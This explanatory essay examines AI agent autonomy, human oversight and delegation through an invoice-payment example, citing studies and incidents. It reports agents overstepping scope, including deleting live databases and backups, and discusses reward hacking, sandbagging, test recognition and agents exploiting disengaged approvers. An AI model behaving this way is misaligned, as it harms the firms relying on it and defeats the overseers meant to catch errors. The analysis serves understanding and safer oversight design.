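The harness also affects how often an agent asks questions. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and in 10.5 percent of runs in another harness, OpenCode. A firm that switches harnesses should therefore test again, even if it keeps the model.

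Training can also improve this judgement. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for relevant questions and penalised irrelevant ones. The model became better at asking and passed more tasks. Training on database work also improved its questions about software. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked questions about 86 percent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask for 84 percent of all instructions, vague or complete.

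Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from ordinary use of the company's models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. This is encouraging, but the comparison does not show how many questions the agent should have asked and didn't.

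### Short instructions and broad access

On the Human-to-Machine Scale, a machine at a higher level needs fewer human inputs, but a short instruction does not by itself show that a machine is autonomous. Suppose two invoice programs each run on the words "pay what we owe". One has standing rules for mismatches, disputes and new suppliers, while the other guesses. Both need equally little from the clerk each day, but only the first deserves a high rating. If the first program also asks before paying an unfamiliar supplier, a rating based on the number of inputs would put it below the one that guesses.

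A short instruction can also give a machine more discretion than anyone intended. Tomašev and his co-authors distinguish "atomic execution", where an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from "open-ended delegation", where it may break up the objective and pursue subgoals it chooses. They want the delegator to decide between the two when assigning the task. Someone who types "sort out the supplier accounts" has probably not considered that choice. Experienced people are especially likely to leave things out, because they overestimate what others know. Tomašev and his co-authors therefore want agents to challenge requests that break no rule but are ambiguous in context.

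Access differs from the other inputs because more of it can make the result worse. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses rely on. A coding agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, but nothing in its instructions confined it there. It deleted the company's live database and the backups. A login that worked only in the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, however vague the instructions.

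In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, agents exceeded the proper scope in 14 to 38 percent of runs on jobs that changed a single object, such as a file or a software package, and in 60 to 77 percent of runs on jobs that went through shared controls, such as traffic routing or alerts. Access determines how far such mistakes can spread, but how much harm they do is a separate question.

Tomašev and his co-authors recommend standing permissions only for routine work that people can easily undo. For high-stakes tasks, an agent should get access when it needs it, for that task only, and with a person's approval where appropriate. The permission should also specify the operations allowed, such as reading certain rows of a database. An agent that delegates part of a task should pass on only the access that part requires. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign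 humans busywork*, the paper criticizes MCP, Anthropic's protocol for connecting agents to tools, for granting either full access or none.

The building firm could apply this by letting its software pay listed suppliers up to a fixed sum, but not add suppliers or change account numbers. Payments to new subcontractors would then stay at Level 2 because the software would lack the access to make them, even if it were capable of handling them, and the firm may be happy to leave them there.

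## Oversight: what the human still does, and how well

A payment that stays at Level 2 on the Human-to-Machine Scale still needs a clerk, but the level does not specify what the clerk does. The clerk might prepare half of each payment by hand, respond to the software's prompts, or only click "approve". People do some of these tasks much better than others.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the agent's user, who is usually a person but can be another AI agent. They regard the level as the developer's choice, so they illustrate all five with the same model, tools and request, which is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

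| Level and role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent involves the user | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | User | Mostly the user, with help on request | When it has a suggestion, which it carries out only with approval | By controlling the whole workflow |
| 2, collaborator | Both (the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it) | Both, on separate parts | Often, to report progress and obstacles | By editing anything or taking over the agent's part |
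| 3, consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Agent | When it needs expertise, preferences or missing information | By commenting, pausing the agent or requesting changes, but perhaps not by taking over |
| 4, approver | Agent, which shows the plan but seeks no feedback | Agent | When it is stuck or about to do something consequential | By approving or rejecting, and by listing in advance what needs approval |
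| 5, observer | Agent | Agent | Never | By switching everything off |

An article behind a paywall shows how the roles differ. The operator runs into the paywall directly, because the operator does the searching while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. A collaborator hears about the paywall from the agent and decides whether to get the article or skip it. A consultant may get a request for the login, but has also advised the agent on which parts of the literature to read closely. An approver gets a prompt for the password, and the agent leaves the article out if the approver doesn't provide it. An observer could learn about the missing article only from the activity log.

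The agent's questions also become easier to answer without much thought. At Level 3 it may ask what the user wants from the finished report, while at Level 4 it has already settled on a casual document in bullet points and asks only for confirmation. Feng and colleagues consider Level 4 ideal for work with many low-stakes decisions, where simply confirming the agent's choices saves the user effort. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where mistakes cannot reach the outside world, and for material so complex that a person's changes would make the result worse.

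An approver in this scheme sees only obstacles and consequential actions. A clerk who must release every payment, as at Level 5 on the Sheridan-Verplank ladder, has more formal control than the approver but also has far more to read. Feng and colleagues would describe the clerk's software as having low autonomy because it must consult someone before each action.

Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep users from approving an agent's actions without checking them. They warn that a misaligned agent could exploit a disengaged user by gradually getting approval for riskier actions. They propose certificates that cap an agent's level, though a cap could not ensure that the user pays attention.

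### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Many organisations instead describe oversight in terms of a loop. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about AI in software security, defines three positions. A person "in the loop" approves each action. A person "on the loop" watches the machine work and can veto or halt it, and a person "out of the loop" learns what it did only afterwards or not at all.

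In Feng and colleagues' scale, the operator and collaborator are in the loop. The consultant is in the loop whenever the agent asks for advice. The approver is in the loop for the few actions the agent submits and, at best, on the loop for everything else. The observer is on the loop while watching and out of the loop otherwise.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "in command" for people who hold ultimate authority over a system's objectives. A finance director can be in command of the invoice software without ever looking at an invoice. The paper's own example blurs this, because it describes a researcher who reviews an AI's safety predictions for a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects them, which is work in the loop. Ghanem's "accountable owner" is a clearer version of the role. The owner decides what the system should do, sets the limits within which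 it may act unsupervised, and answers for the outcome even when nobody supervises it.

Writers use the same terms for different roles, which can cause mistakes, so it is safer to describe what the person does than to rely on a label. Lubars and Tan use "human in the loop" for a person who assists the software, while Ghanem uses it for one who approves what the software does. Ghanem also uses "operator" for someone who approves individual actions, but Feng and colleagues use it for someone who does most of the work.

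Kandikatla and Radeljić say people should be in the loop for high and medium risks and on the loop for low ones. This makes sense only if closer involvement gives more protection. They also quote a 2022 paper by Ben Green, who studies government algorithms and concluded that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions".

### What happens when people only supervise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a related argument in a 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. As Ghanem summarises it, reliable automation means that people have to take over less often, but the cases they take over are more demanding and they are less practised at handling them. For example, a clerk who matches invoices by hand learns what each supplier's paperwork looks like. After two years of approving the software's work, the same clerk has to judge only the unusual cases and has less of the experience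 needed to do so.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, name three jobs that suit people badly: supervising a machine, monitoring it for rare events, and passively accepting or rejecting what it does. The approver's job is close to passively accepting or rejecting, and the observer's is close to monitoring. People in such jobs tend to miss changes, trust the machine too much, lose track of what is going on and forget how to do the work themselves.

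Kaber and Endsley give two examples from aviation. On a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, the autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the crew did not notice in time, and the jet fell thousands of feet before they regained control. In Detroit in 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew did not check that the wings were set for take-off, relying instead on a system that should have warned them that they were not. The system failed, and all but one of the people on board died.

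Experiments have reproduced some of these problems. In one from 1995, people worked on a navigation task with an expert system, an early kind of AI that gives advice from stored rules. When the system failed, those who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do. People kept better track when they had more control over the task before the failure.

Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation, from manual to fully automatic, on 30 students. Coloured boxes drifted towards the centre of a screen, and the students earned rewards for eliminating them before they arrived. In half of the trials the automation cut out three times, for a minute each time. The students eliminated the most boxes when they planned and the computer only helped to carry out the plan. They did worse when the computer also helped to devise strategies, possibly because considering its suggestions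 was extra work. Although help with carrying out the task improved normal performance the most, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a later paper on the same ten levels, reports that removing people from this part of the task made it harder for them to recover from a failure.

By 2014 researchers had pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, and had calculated a rank correlation for each outcome. A correlation of +1 would mean that the outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

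| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved normal performance and worsened recovery. The workload result is weak, since workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. The results for awareness also varied.

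The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, the second and third stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model. In the six experiments that spanned both stages, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for recovery, although only two of the six appear to have measured recovery. In the invoice office, this would be the change from software that highlights a mismatch to software that recommends paying anyway.

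In the pooled results of *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, each added degree of automation seemed to make recovery somewhat worse, so there was no safe middle level to recommend. These results do not support the common assumption, described in the paper, that a medium degree of automation brings the benefits while keeping people sufficiently involved.

These findings call for some caution. The correlations show how consistently performance fell after a breakdown, not how far. Most participants were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Research on cars has not settled the question either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the literature as mixed, although some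 studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on.

A more important difference for AI agents is how they fail. In the recovery experiments, the automation stopped and people had to take over. An invoice agent is more likely to keep running and pay one wrong invoice among hundreds of correct ones, so the clerk first has to notice the error.

### How well people check AI agents

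Automation bias threatens human oversight. Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey that found this bias in both experts and novices, and found that training and instructions did little to prevent it. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of the bias. This requirement is reasonable, but on the review's evidence, awareness is not enough. In another study Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think their code was secure.

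Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct recent test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

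Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own code. That could explain a low average, but it less easily explains why they got worse as the prompts accumulated.

Ordinary use gives a similar impression. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People have more to judge in a plan than in the hundredth request to run a routine command. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had also written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

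In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops), compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

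Anthropic suggests that experienced users move from approving every step to watching and stepping in, or from in the loop to on the loop. This is plausible, but users interrupt for different reasons. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In others, Claude was slow or doing too much, or the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. A higher interruption rate therefore does not necessarily mean that users catch errors at a higher rate.

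The data cannot show how many errors users missed, because nobody planted any or checked the finished work independently, nor can they show that experience caused the change. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some people may have adjusted a setting they disliked, and experienced users may have taken on harder tasks that needed more correction. The figures come from one company's product and mostly concern software, which people can run and test before release, whereas a payment is harder to test. Since August 2026, an automated check has by default replaced most prompts in new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, so the study describes an arrangement that many users no longer have.

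The same study looked at the use of Anthropic's models in other companies' software. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. But a person may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic could not observe it.

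Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) summarises a Stanford University group's study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. The study found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. More than half of the conversations involved delegating work that affected other people or was hard to undo. People who directed the work varied in how well they understood what Claude gave them, so someone can act as Feng and colleagues' operator or collaborator and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

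### Approving 400 payments a day

Ghanem lists seven conditions for a review to be worth having, each with an indicator that an organisation can measure. Suppose the invoice office grows until one clerk must approve 400 payments in a seven-hour day, which leaves 63 seconds for each. If it takes three minutes to compare an invoice with its order and delivery note, the office needs three clerks to check them all.

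| Condition | Indicator | The clerk with 400 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The clerk catches planted errors without the software's help | Likely to fail eventually, unless the clerk regularly matches invoices by hand |
| Time | A typical review fits into the time available | Fails, with 63 seconds for a three-minute check |
| Information | Decision records include the evidence, its source and the machine's uncertainty | Passes if the screen shows the documents as well as a summary |
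| Judgement before verdict | The clerk records an opinion before seeing the software's | Fails if each payment arrives with a recommendation to approve |
| Vigilance | The clerk keeps catching planted errors and overrides the software about as often as it is wrong | Probably fails as the day goes on |
| Organisational independence | The clerk does not report to the team that runs the software | Depends on the firm |
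| Authority to halt | Drills show that the clerk can stop payments in time | Passes if the clerk can hold a payment run before the bank sends it |

The time condition alone disqualifies the arrangement. Ghanem holds that a person who cannot meet the conditions "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". The firm could still accurately describe every payment as human-approved.

The override rate is a useful check because most firms already have the data. If the software is wrong about 1 percent of the time, the clerk should reject around four payments a day. A clerk who has rejected none in a month is not reviewing them. If the clerk did only as well as Anthropic's testers, about 17 of the 20 bad payments each week would go through. This is only a rough guide because the testers were reviewing computer commands, not invoices, but a firm can measure its own rate by planting errors.

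Planted errors can still give too favourable a picture if they are easier to spot than the ones the software makes. Ghanem therefore compares the two with a ratio, written ρ:

ρ = share of all cases where an error gets through ÷ (machine's error rate × reviewer's miss rate on planted errors)

Suppose the software gets 2 percent of payments wrong and the clerk misses 30 percent of planted errors. If the clerk's mistakes were independent of the software's, 0.6 percent of all payments would be wrong and get through, and ρ would be 1. If the true figure is 1.2 percent, ρ is 2, and the clerk misses the software's errors twice as often as planted ones. This could happen because both rely on the same misleading scan, or because the clerk reads the software's explanation first and finds it convincing.

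Ghanem would change this arrangement rather than ask the clerk to concentrate harder. For large numbers of reversible actions, the paper recommends letting the machine act within limits set by an accountable person, and auditing a sample afterwards. The office might let the software pay 360 invoices from regular suppliers, because the office can recover any overpayments from them. The clerk would spend two hours reviewing the other 40 properly and another two auditing 40 of the 360. That leaves three hours for other work, including matching some invoices by hand to stay in practice.

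Ghanem expects a sampled audit to catch more than approval of every action when volumes are high, but presents this as an untested hypothesis. It cannot be true of isolated errors in this office, because a sample of 40 out of 360 will include only one in nine of them, which is no better than Anthropic's testers managed. The sample is more likely to catch an error that repeats. If the software misreads one supplier's new invoice layout and gets 20 payments wrong, the sample has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one, and the clerk can then look for the rest. The audit is therefore good at finding faults in the software but poor at finding a single forged invoice, so forgeries need a separate check before payment.

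### Redesigning oversight or avoiding the level

Oversight is worth redesigning because people's performance depends heavily on how an organisation involves them. Users who accept nearly every permission prompt reject more than a third of plans. In research that Ghanem cites, people relied on a machine more critically when they had to form their own judgement before seeing its answer, and their vigilance recovered when the machine's reliability varied. Product makers can also give people a better moment to intervene. After an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes in 2025, the company separated test data from live data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

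Anthropic similarly advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It recommends that they look instead at whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. According to Kandikatla and Radeljić, Green goes further and wants institutions, not individual reviewers, to be the main safeguard. He argues that human oversight policies legitimize faulty government algorithms without fixing them.

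Some researchers think certain levels are a mistake however well they are designed. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a paper in which Kaber discusses this criticism, along with the complaint that levels do not specify who is responsible for the outcome. SAE Level 3 is the obvious candidate, because the person must stay ready to take over but has almost nothing to do that would keep them ready. Kaber's version of Level 3 involves more human interaction than SAE's.

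A supervisor in that position may serve mainly to take the blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić mention the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. In medicine, for example, clinicians and patients may take the blame for failures that began inside an AI system they could not understand.

Human oversight depends heavily on whether a person has time to understand a problem before it causes harm. Nobody has shown that better screens or more training can make up for a lack of time. Ghanem accepts this for decisions that a machine must make faster than a competent person could review them. A person cannot approve such decisions, so the choice is between letting the machine act within preset limits and not automating them. In a car, the equivalent choice is between keeping the person driving and building a system that can stop the car itself.

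Payments usually leave more time for review, so redesigning the review is more promising there. However, the evidence that redesign works is weaker than the evidence that the usual arrangement fails. Users may reject plans because they dislike them rather than because they have found errors, and no experiment described here tested a redesigned review over months of routine work. For a first payment to an unknown supplier abroad, the office would do better to use the software only to collect the documents and point out discrepancies. The clerk would then decide whether to pay before seeing any recommendation.

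## Dependence: how far accuracy and alignment rest on humans

If a clerk stops checking the payments a firm's software handles, the harm depends on what the checks added. They may have added nothing because the software was right anyway. Otherwise, the clerk was either catching the software's errors or keeping it to the firm's aim. A machine can depend on humans for accuracy without depending on them for alignment, or the reverse.

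Suppose the building firm's software copies quantities from photographs of handwritten delivery notes. The firm wants faithful copies, and that is what the software is designed to produce, but it misreads some 1s as 7s. The software is aligned but inaccurate, and anyone who has the paper note can correct the mistakes.

Suppose the software also decides whom to pay first when cash is short. The director wants small subcontractors paid first because they cannot afford to wait. However, the developers trained the software to keep cash in the bank, so it predicts which suppliers will put up with a delay and pays them last. Small subcontractors need the work and rarely complain, so they wait longest. The predictions and the sums are nearly always right, so the software is accurate, but it is misaligned. A clerk who compares payments with orders will find nothing wrong, and only someone who knows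 what the director wants can correct it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly writes that a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement, but it shows why a high score on difficult problems isn't enough to determine the second kind of dependence.

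A firm can record accuracy and alignment errors separately. Whenever clerks change a payment, they note whether the software made a mistake or correctly did something the firm didn't want. Better scans would reduce the accuracy errors, and clearer instructions might reduce the alignment errors.

### Estimating an error rate

A firm needs to know the machine's error rate when it works alone to find out how much the firm depends on error-catching. The error rate after review reflects both the machine's performance and the clerk's. In the earlier case, the software got 2 percent of payments wrong, but the clerk caught the errors in 1.4 percent, so only 0.6 percent went out wrong.

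The firm first decides what counts as an error and what conditions the software will work under. It then draws invoices at random from last year's files, because people who pick examples by hand tend to pick tidy ones. Someone works out the correct payment for each invoice without seeing the software's answer. The software then processes all the invoices without help, and the firm counts the errors.

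The count may well be zero, which does not mean that the error rate is zero. A simple rule, the "rule of three", gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

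The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For an office with 400 payments a day, where a clerk needs three minutes to work out the right answer for each test invoice, the rule gives these results.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong payments this would still allow | Clerk's time to prepare the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 40 a day | 1.5 hours |
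| 300 | 1% | 4 a day | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a week | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five weeks | 1,500 hours |

With 95 percent confidence, 300 runs without an error support the claim that software fails less than 1 percent of the time, and 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1 percent. The confidence level is 95 percent because software that fails exactly 1 percent of the time would still complete 300 runs without an error about 5 percent of the time. The true failure rate may be far below these limits, but a short trial cannot show this.

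A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent after 300 trials. The firm would then need about 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to support "below 1 percent".

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the 300 invoices use only 12 layouts, and the software reads each layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The firm has then run closer to 12 independent trials than 300. It can conclude only that the software probably misreads fewer than 22 percent of the layouts its suppliers might use. (The exact formula gives a slightly lower bound than 3/n at such small numbers.) The first misread invoice could come from a new subcontractor with a new layout.

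### Machines that guess

Two programs with the same error rate can depend on people to very different degrees. For example, a clerk can concentrate on doubtful invoices if the program flags them, but must check every invoice to find the errors if it doesn't.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this difference for factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and gives the share on which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none:

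guessing rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

"Guessing rate" is a plainer name, though some of the wrong answers may be confident mistakes rather than guesses. Either way, the model answered when it should have deferred.

The most accurate model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12 percent wrong. That makes its guessing rate about 57 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) supplies the figures for two of Google's models, which answer fewer questions but guess much less. For every 100 questions, the results are roughly these:

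| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Which of these would be the best delegate depends on how serious a wrong answer is. Suppose a clerk correctly handles every question the model does not answer. Replacing Argon with Fable saves the clerk 41 questions but lets through 10 more wrong answers. Fable is the better choice if preventing one wrong answer is worth less than the clerk's work on about four questions. If it is worth more, Argon is better, even though it is 31 points less accurate.

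Accuracy and guessing can also change separately. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a higher rate, 59 percent, for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose accuracy is second only to Fable's. Guessing can also vary with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 11 percent of the time at high effort but only 4 percent at medium effort.

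Published rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2 percent within hours. Both figures are far below the 51 percent from Artificial Analysis. A buyer who saw only the launch post might think the model almost never guesses.

None of these figures gives the rate for invoices, because finding a total on a page is a different task from recalling a fact. The firm can measure its own rate by giving the software some invoices that nobody could judge from the documents, such as ones with no delivery note, and counting how many it pays anyway.

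### Why clean tests are weaker evidence of alignment

The rule of three holds only if the trials resemble the real work. This is a fairly safe assumption for reading digits, because a smudged 7 is as hard to read in a test as in practice. In tests of factual knowledge, a common distortion is that models may have seen the questions before, but testers can check for this. Artificial Analysis compared published questions with secret ones across 86 models and found an average difference in net score of only 0.2 points.

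Secret questions do not solve the problem for alignment, partly because two different aims can produce the same behaviour in every trial. Software that aims to pay what the firm owes and software that aims to empty the queue will both pay 300 invoices that match their orders, and both would pay another 3,000. To tell them apart, the firm needs trials in which the two aims conflict, such as a long queue full of invoices that do not match. Someone has to think of the wrong aim before they can design those trials.

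The other difficulty is that a system may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Suppose it recognises a share d of the trials and behaves well in all of them. Only the remaining trials reveal anything about its behaviour at work, so the upper bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ ((1 − d) × n)

If the software recognises 95 percent of 3,000 trials as tests, only the other 150 are informative. A record with no failures then supports a failure rate below 2 percent, instead of below 0.1 percent. If the software recognises every trial, the record puts no upper limit on the failure rate. The firm usually does not know what share the software recognises, so it cannot simply correct for it.

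Mowshowitz warns that GPT-6.2 Astra's test results could mislead because of "reward hacking" (earning a high grade without doing what the grade is supposed to measure) or "sandbagging" (deliberately performing below one's ability). He thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will favour, which may differ from what the user intended, but he does not say how often this happens. If he is right, a firm that uses an AI grader to mark its 3,000 trials could record no failures where a human grader would have found some.

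One remedy is to rely on audits of a sample of real payments, so that the software has no separate test to recognise. But any failure the audits find will already have cost money, and ordinary work may take years to produce a situation in which a wrong aim would matter.

### Handing over every decision or only some

A firm will therefore never be certain that its software is aligned, so it needs to know how much misalignment it can accept. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a choice under uncertainty about how accurate the machine's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and which options and problems it has access to (its "reach").

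They begin with a machine that has the same values as the person and differs only in its beliefs. The person "totally trusts" the machine if the following holds for every quantity X and every threshold t:

E[X | the machine's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

Here E is the person's expectation. The condition means that whenever the person learns that the machine expects at least t, the person also expects at least t. Kevin Dorst and others proved in 2021 that a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if this condition holds.

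A single exception is enough to break it. Suppose the software estimates the profit on building jobs, and the director knows that jobs it estimates at £8,000 or more make only £6,000 on average. If the software must choose between such a job and a guaranteed £8,000, it will choose the job and cost the firm £2,000 on average, so the director should not delegate that decision.

An imperfect machine can still warrant total trust. In an example from the paper, two states of the world are equally likely, and the machine gives the true one a probability of 80 percent in one state and 90 percent in the other. Since the true state always gets the higher probability, a person who has no idea which state is true should let the machine decide.

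The condition becomes much stricter when the person's and the machine's values may also differ. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person should hand over every decision only if, after learning what the machine believes and values, they would agree with it about every choice. This means that if the person would then strictly prefer one option to another, the machine must prefer it as well.

Suppose the machine might be of a kind that picks option B where the person would pick A. The proof then constructs a choice between A and B that matters only if the machine is of that kind. Handing over this choice can only do harm, so the person cannot hand over every decision.

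The result therefore relies on what the paper calls "richness", the assumption that any two options can be spliced together in this way. A building firm doesn't face every conceivable choice, and if it limits what it hands over, it may never face the harmful ones.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with bets on rain. A ticket pays £1 if it rains, and the person thinks rain is as likely as not. The adviser is far too cautious. It puts the chance of rain at 60 percent when rain is certain and at 40 percent when rain is impossible, and the person knows it errs in this way. If the ticket costs 50p, the person expects to gain nothing by deciding alone. The adviser buys only when it will rain, so handing over the decision gains 25p on average. At any other price, handing over is at least as good as deciding alone. Yet the two would disagree about a 90p ticket if the adviser put the chance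 of rain at 60 percent. The person would know that rain was certain and want to buy, but the adviser would refuse.

### A worked example with invoices

The rain adviser has the right values and poor estimates. The same reasoning can apply to software with good estimates and the wrong values.

Suppose a firm receives 100 invoices from regular suppliers, and eight are wrong. Paying a correct invoice promptly earns a £10 discount, paying a wrong one costs £90, and holding an invoice costs nothing. Nobody has time to check them, so without the software the firm pays them all and gains £200 (92 × £10 − 8 × £90).

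The software can sort the invoices into 80 that are all correct, 15 doubtful ones of which three are wrong, and five that are all wrong. Given these costs, the firm should pay an invoice only if the chance of an error is below 10 percent. Software with the firm's values would pay the first 80, and the firm would gain £800. But the developers rewarded this software for emptying the queue, so it pays any invoice with less than a 30 percent chance of error, including the doubtful ones, and the firm gains £650. The misalignment costs the firm £150, but handing over the task still leaves it £450 better off than paying every invoice.

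The outcome is different for first payments to new suppliers. Suppose the proportions are the same but a wrong payment costs £2,000, because the firm won't get the money back. Without the software, the firm holds each of these invoices until someone phones the supplier.

| 100 invoices from | Without the software | Software with the firm's values | Software that favours an empty queue |
|---|---|---|---|
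| Regular suppliers | £200 | £800 | £650 |
| New suppliers | £0 | £800 | −£5,080 |

The software is equally accurate and equally misaligned in both rows, but the firm should hand over only the regular suppliers. This holds even if the software is much more strongly biased towards an empty queue, because at worst it would pay every invoice, which the firm already does.

The firm should let the software handle payments to new suppliers only if it thinks the chance that the software favours an empty queue is below about 14 percent.

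The firm would also need better evidence of accuracy. The table is calculated on the assumption that the first group of 80 contains no errors. If 1 percent of them were wrong, even perfectly aligned software would lose about £800 on new suppliers, while the error would cost only £80 on regular suppliers. The break-even error rate for new suppliers is about 0.5 percent, so 300 error-free trials are not enough and the firm would need about 600.

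The comparison also depends on what the firm would do without the software. A clerk who checked all 100 regular invoices and caught 70 percent of the errors would bring in £704, more than the misaligned software. But the checks would take five hours at three minutes each, so the software is still slightly better if the clerk earns more than about £11 an hour.

Finally, the firm has to keep the two kinds of invoice apart. Each regular invoice that the misaligned software handles gains the firm £4.50, and each new-supplier invoice loses it about £51. If more than about 8 percent of the invoices came from new suppliers, the firm would lose money overall. Reach matters here because software that can add suppliers to the list can change the mix by itself.

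Reach can also favour delegation. In another of the paper's examples, a helper has the same beliefs and values as the person but can reach two more boxes of money. Both are safe to open, so this extra reach alone makes the helper worth employing.

One of the paper's examples of acceptable misalignment fails this kind of check. Alice may open a box that is equally likely to hold −$400, $25, $100 or $225. She leaves it shut because she would lose money on average. Bob can rule out one amount that isn't in the box before deciding for her, but he gives large sums less weight than she does, and he charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate. But given the outcomes they list, she would lose an average of about $2 per box, even if she paid Bob only when he opened it. His help is worth about $23 to her before his fee, so the example would support their general point if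 he charged less.

The theory also assumes that people and machines choose consistently, always taking the option with the highest expected value as they judge it. Herrmann and colleagues admit that this is rarely true of neural networks. They argue that handing over everything can only be more difficult with systems that are harder to understand, which seems right. The encouraging result for a single class of decisions is less secure, because it relies on the software weighing next month's payments as it weighed those in the trial, and a clean test record may not show that it will.

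### The most accurate machine may not be the best delegate

A firm that hands over only some of its invoices should also choose its software for how well it handles those invoices. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who decides, from what they can see, whether to handle a case or give it to a machine that has different information and acts without review. It shows that the most accurate machine across all cases can be a much worse choice than one designed for the cases people will give it.

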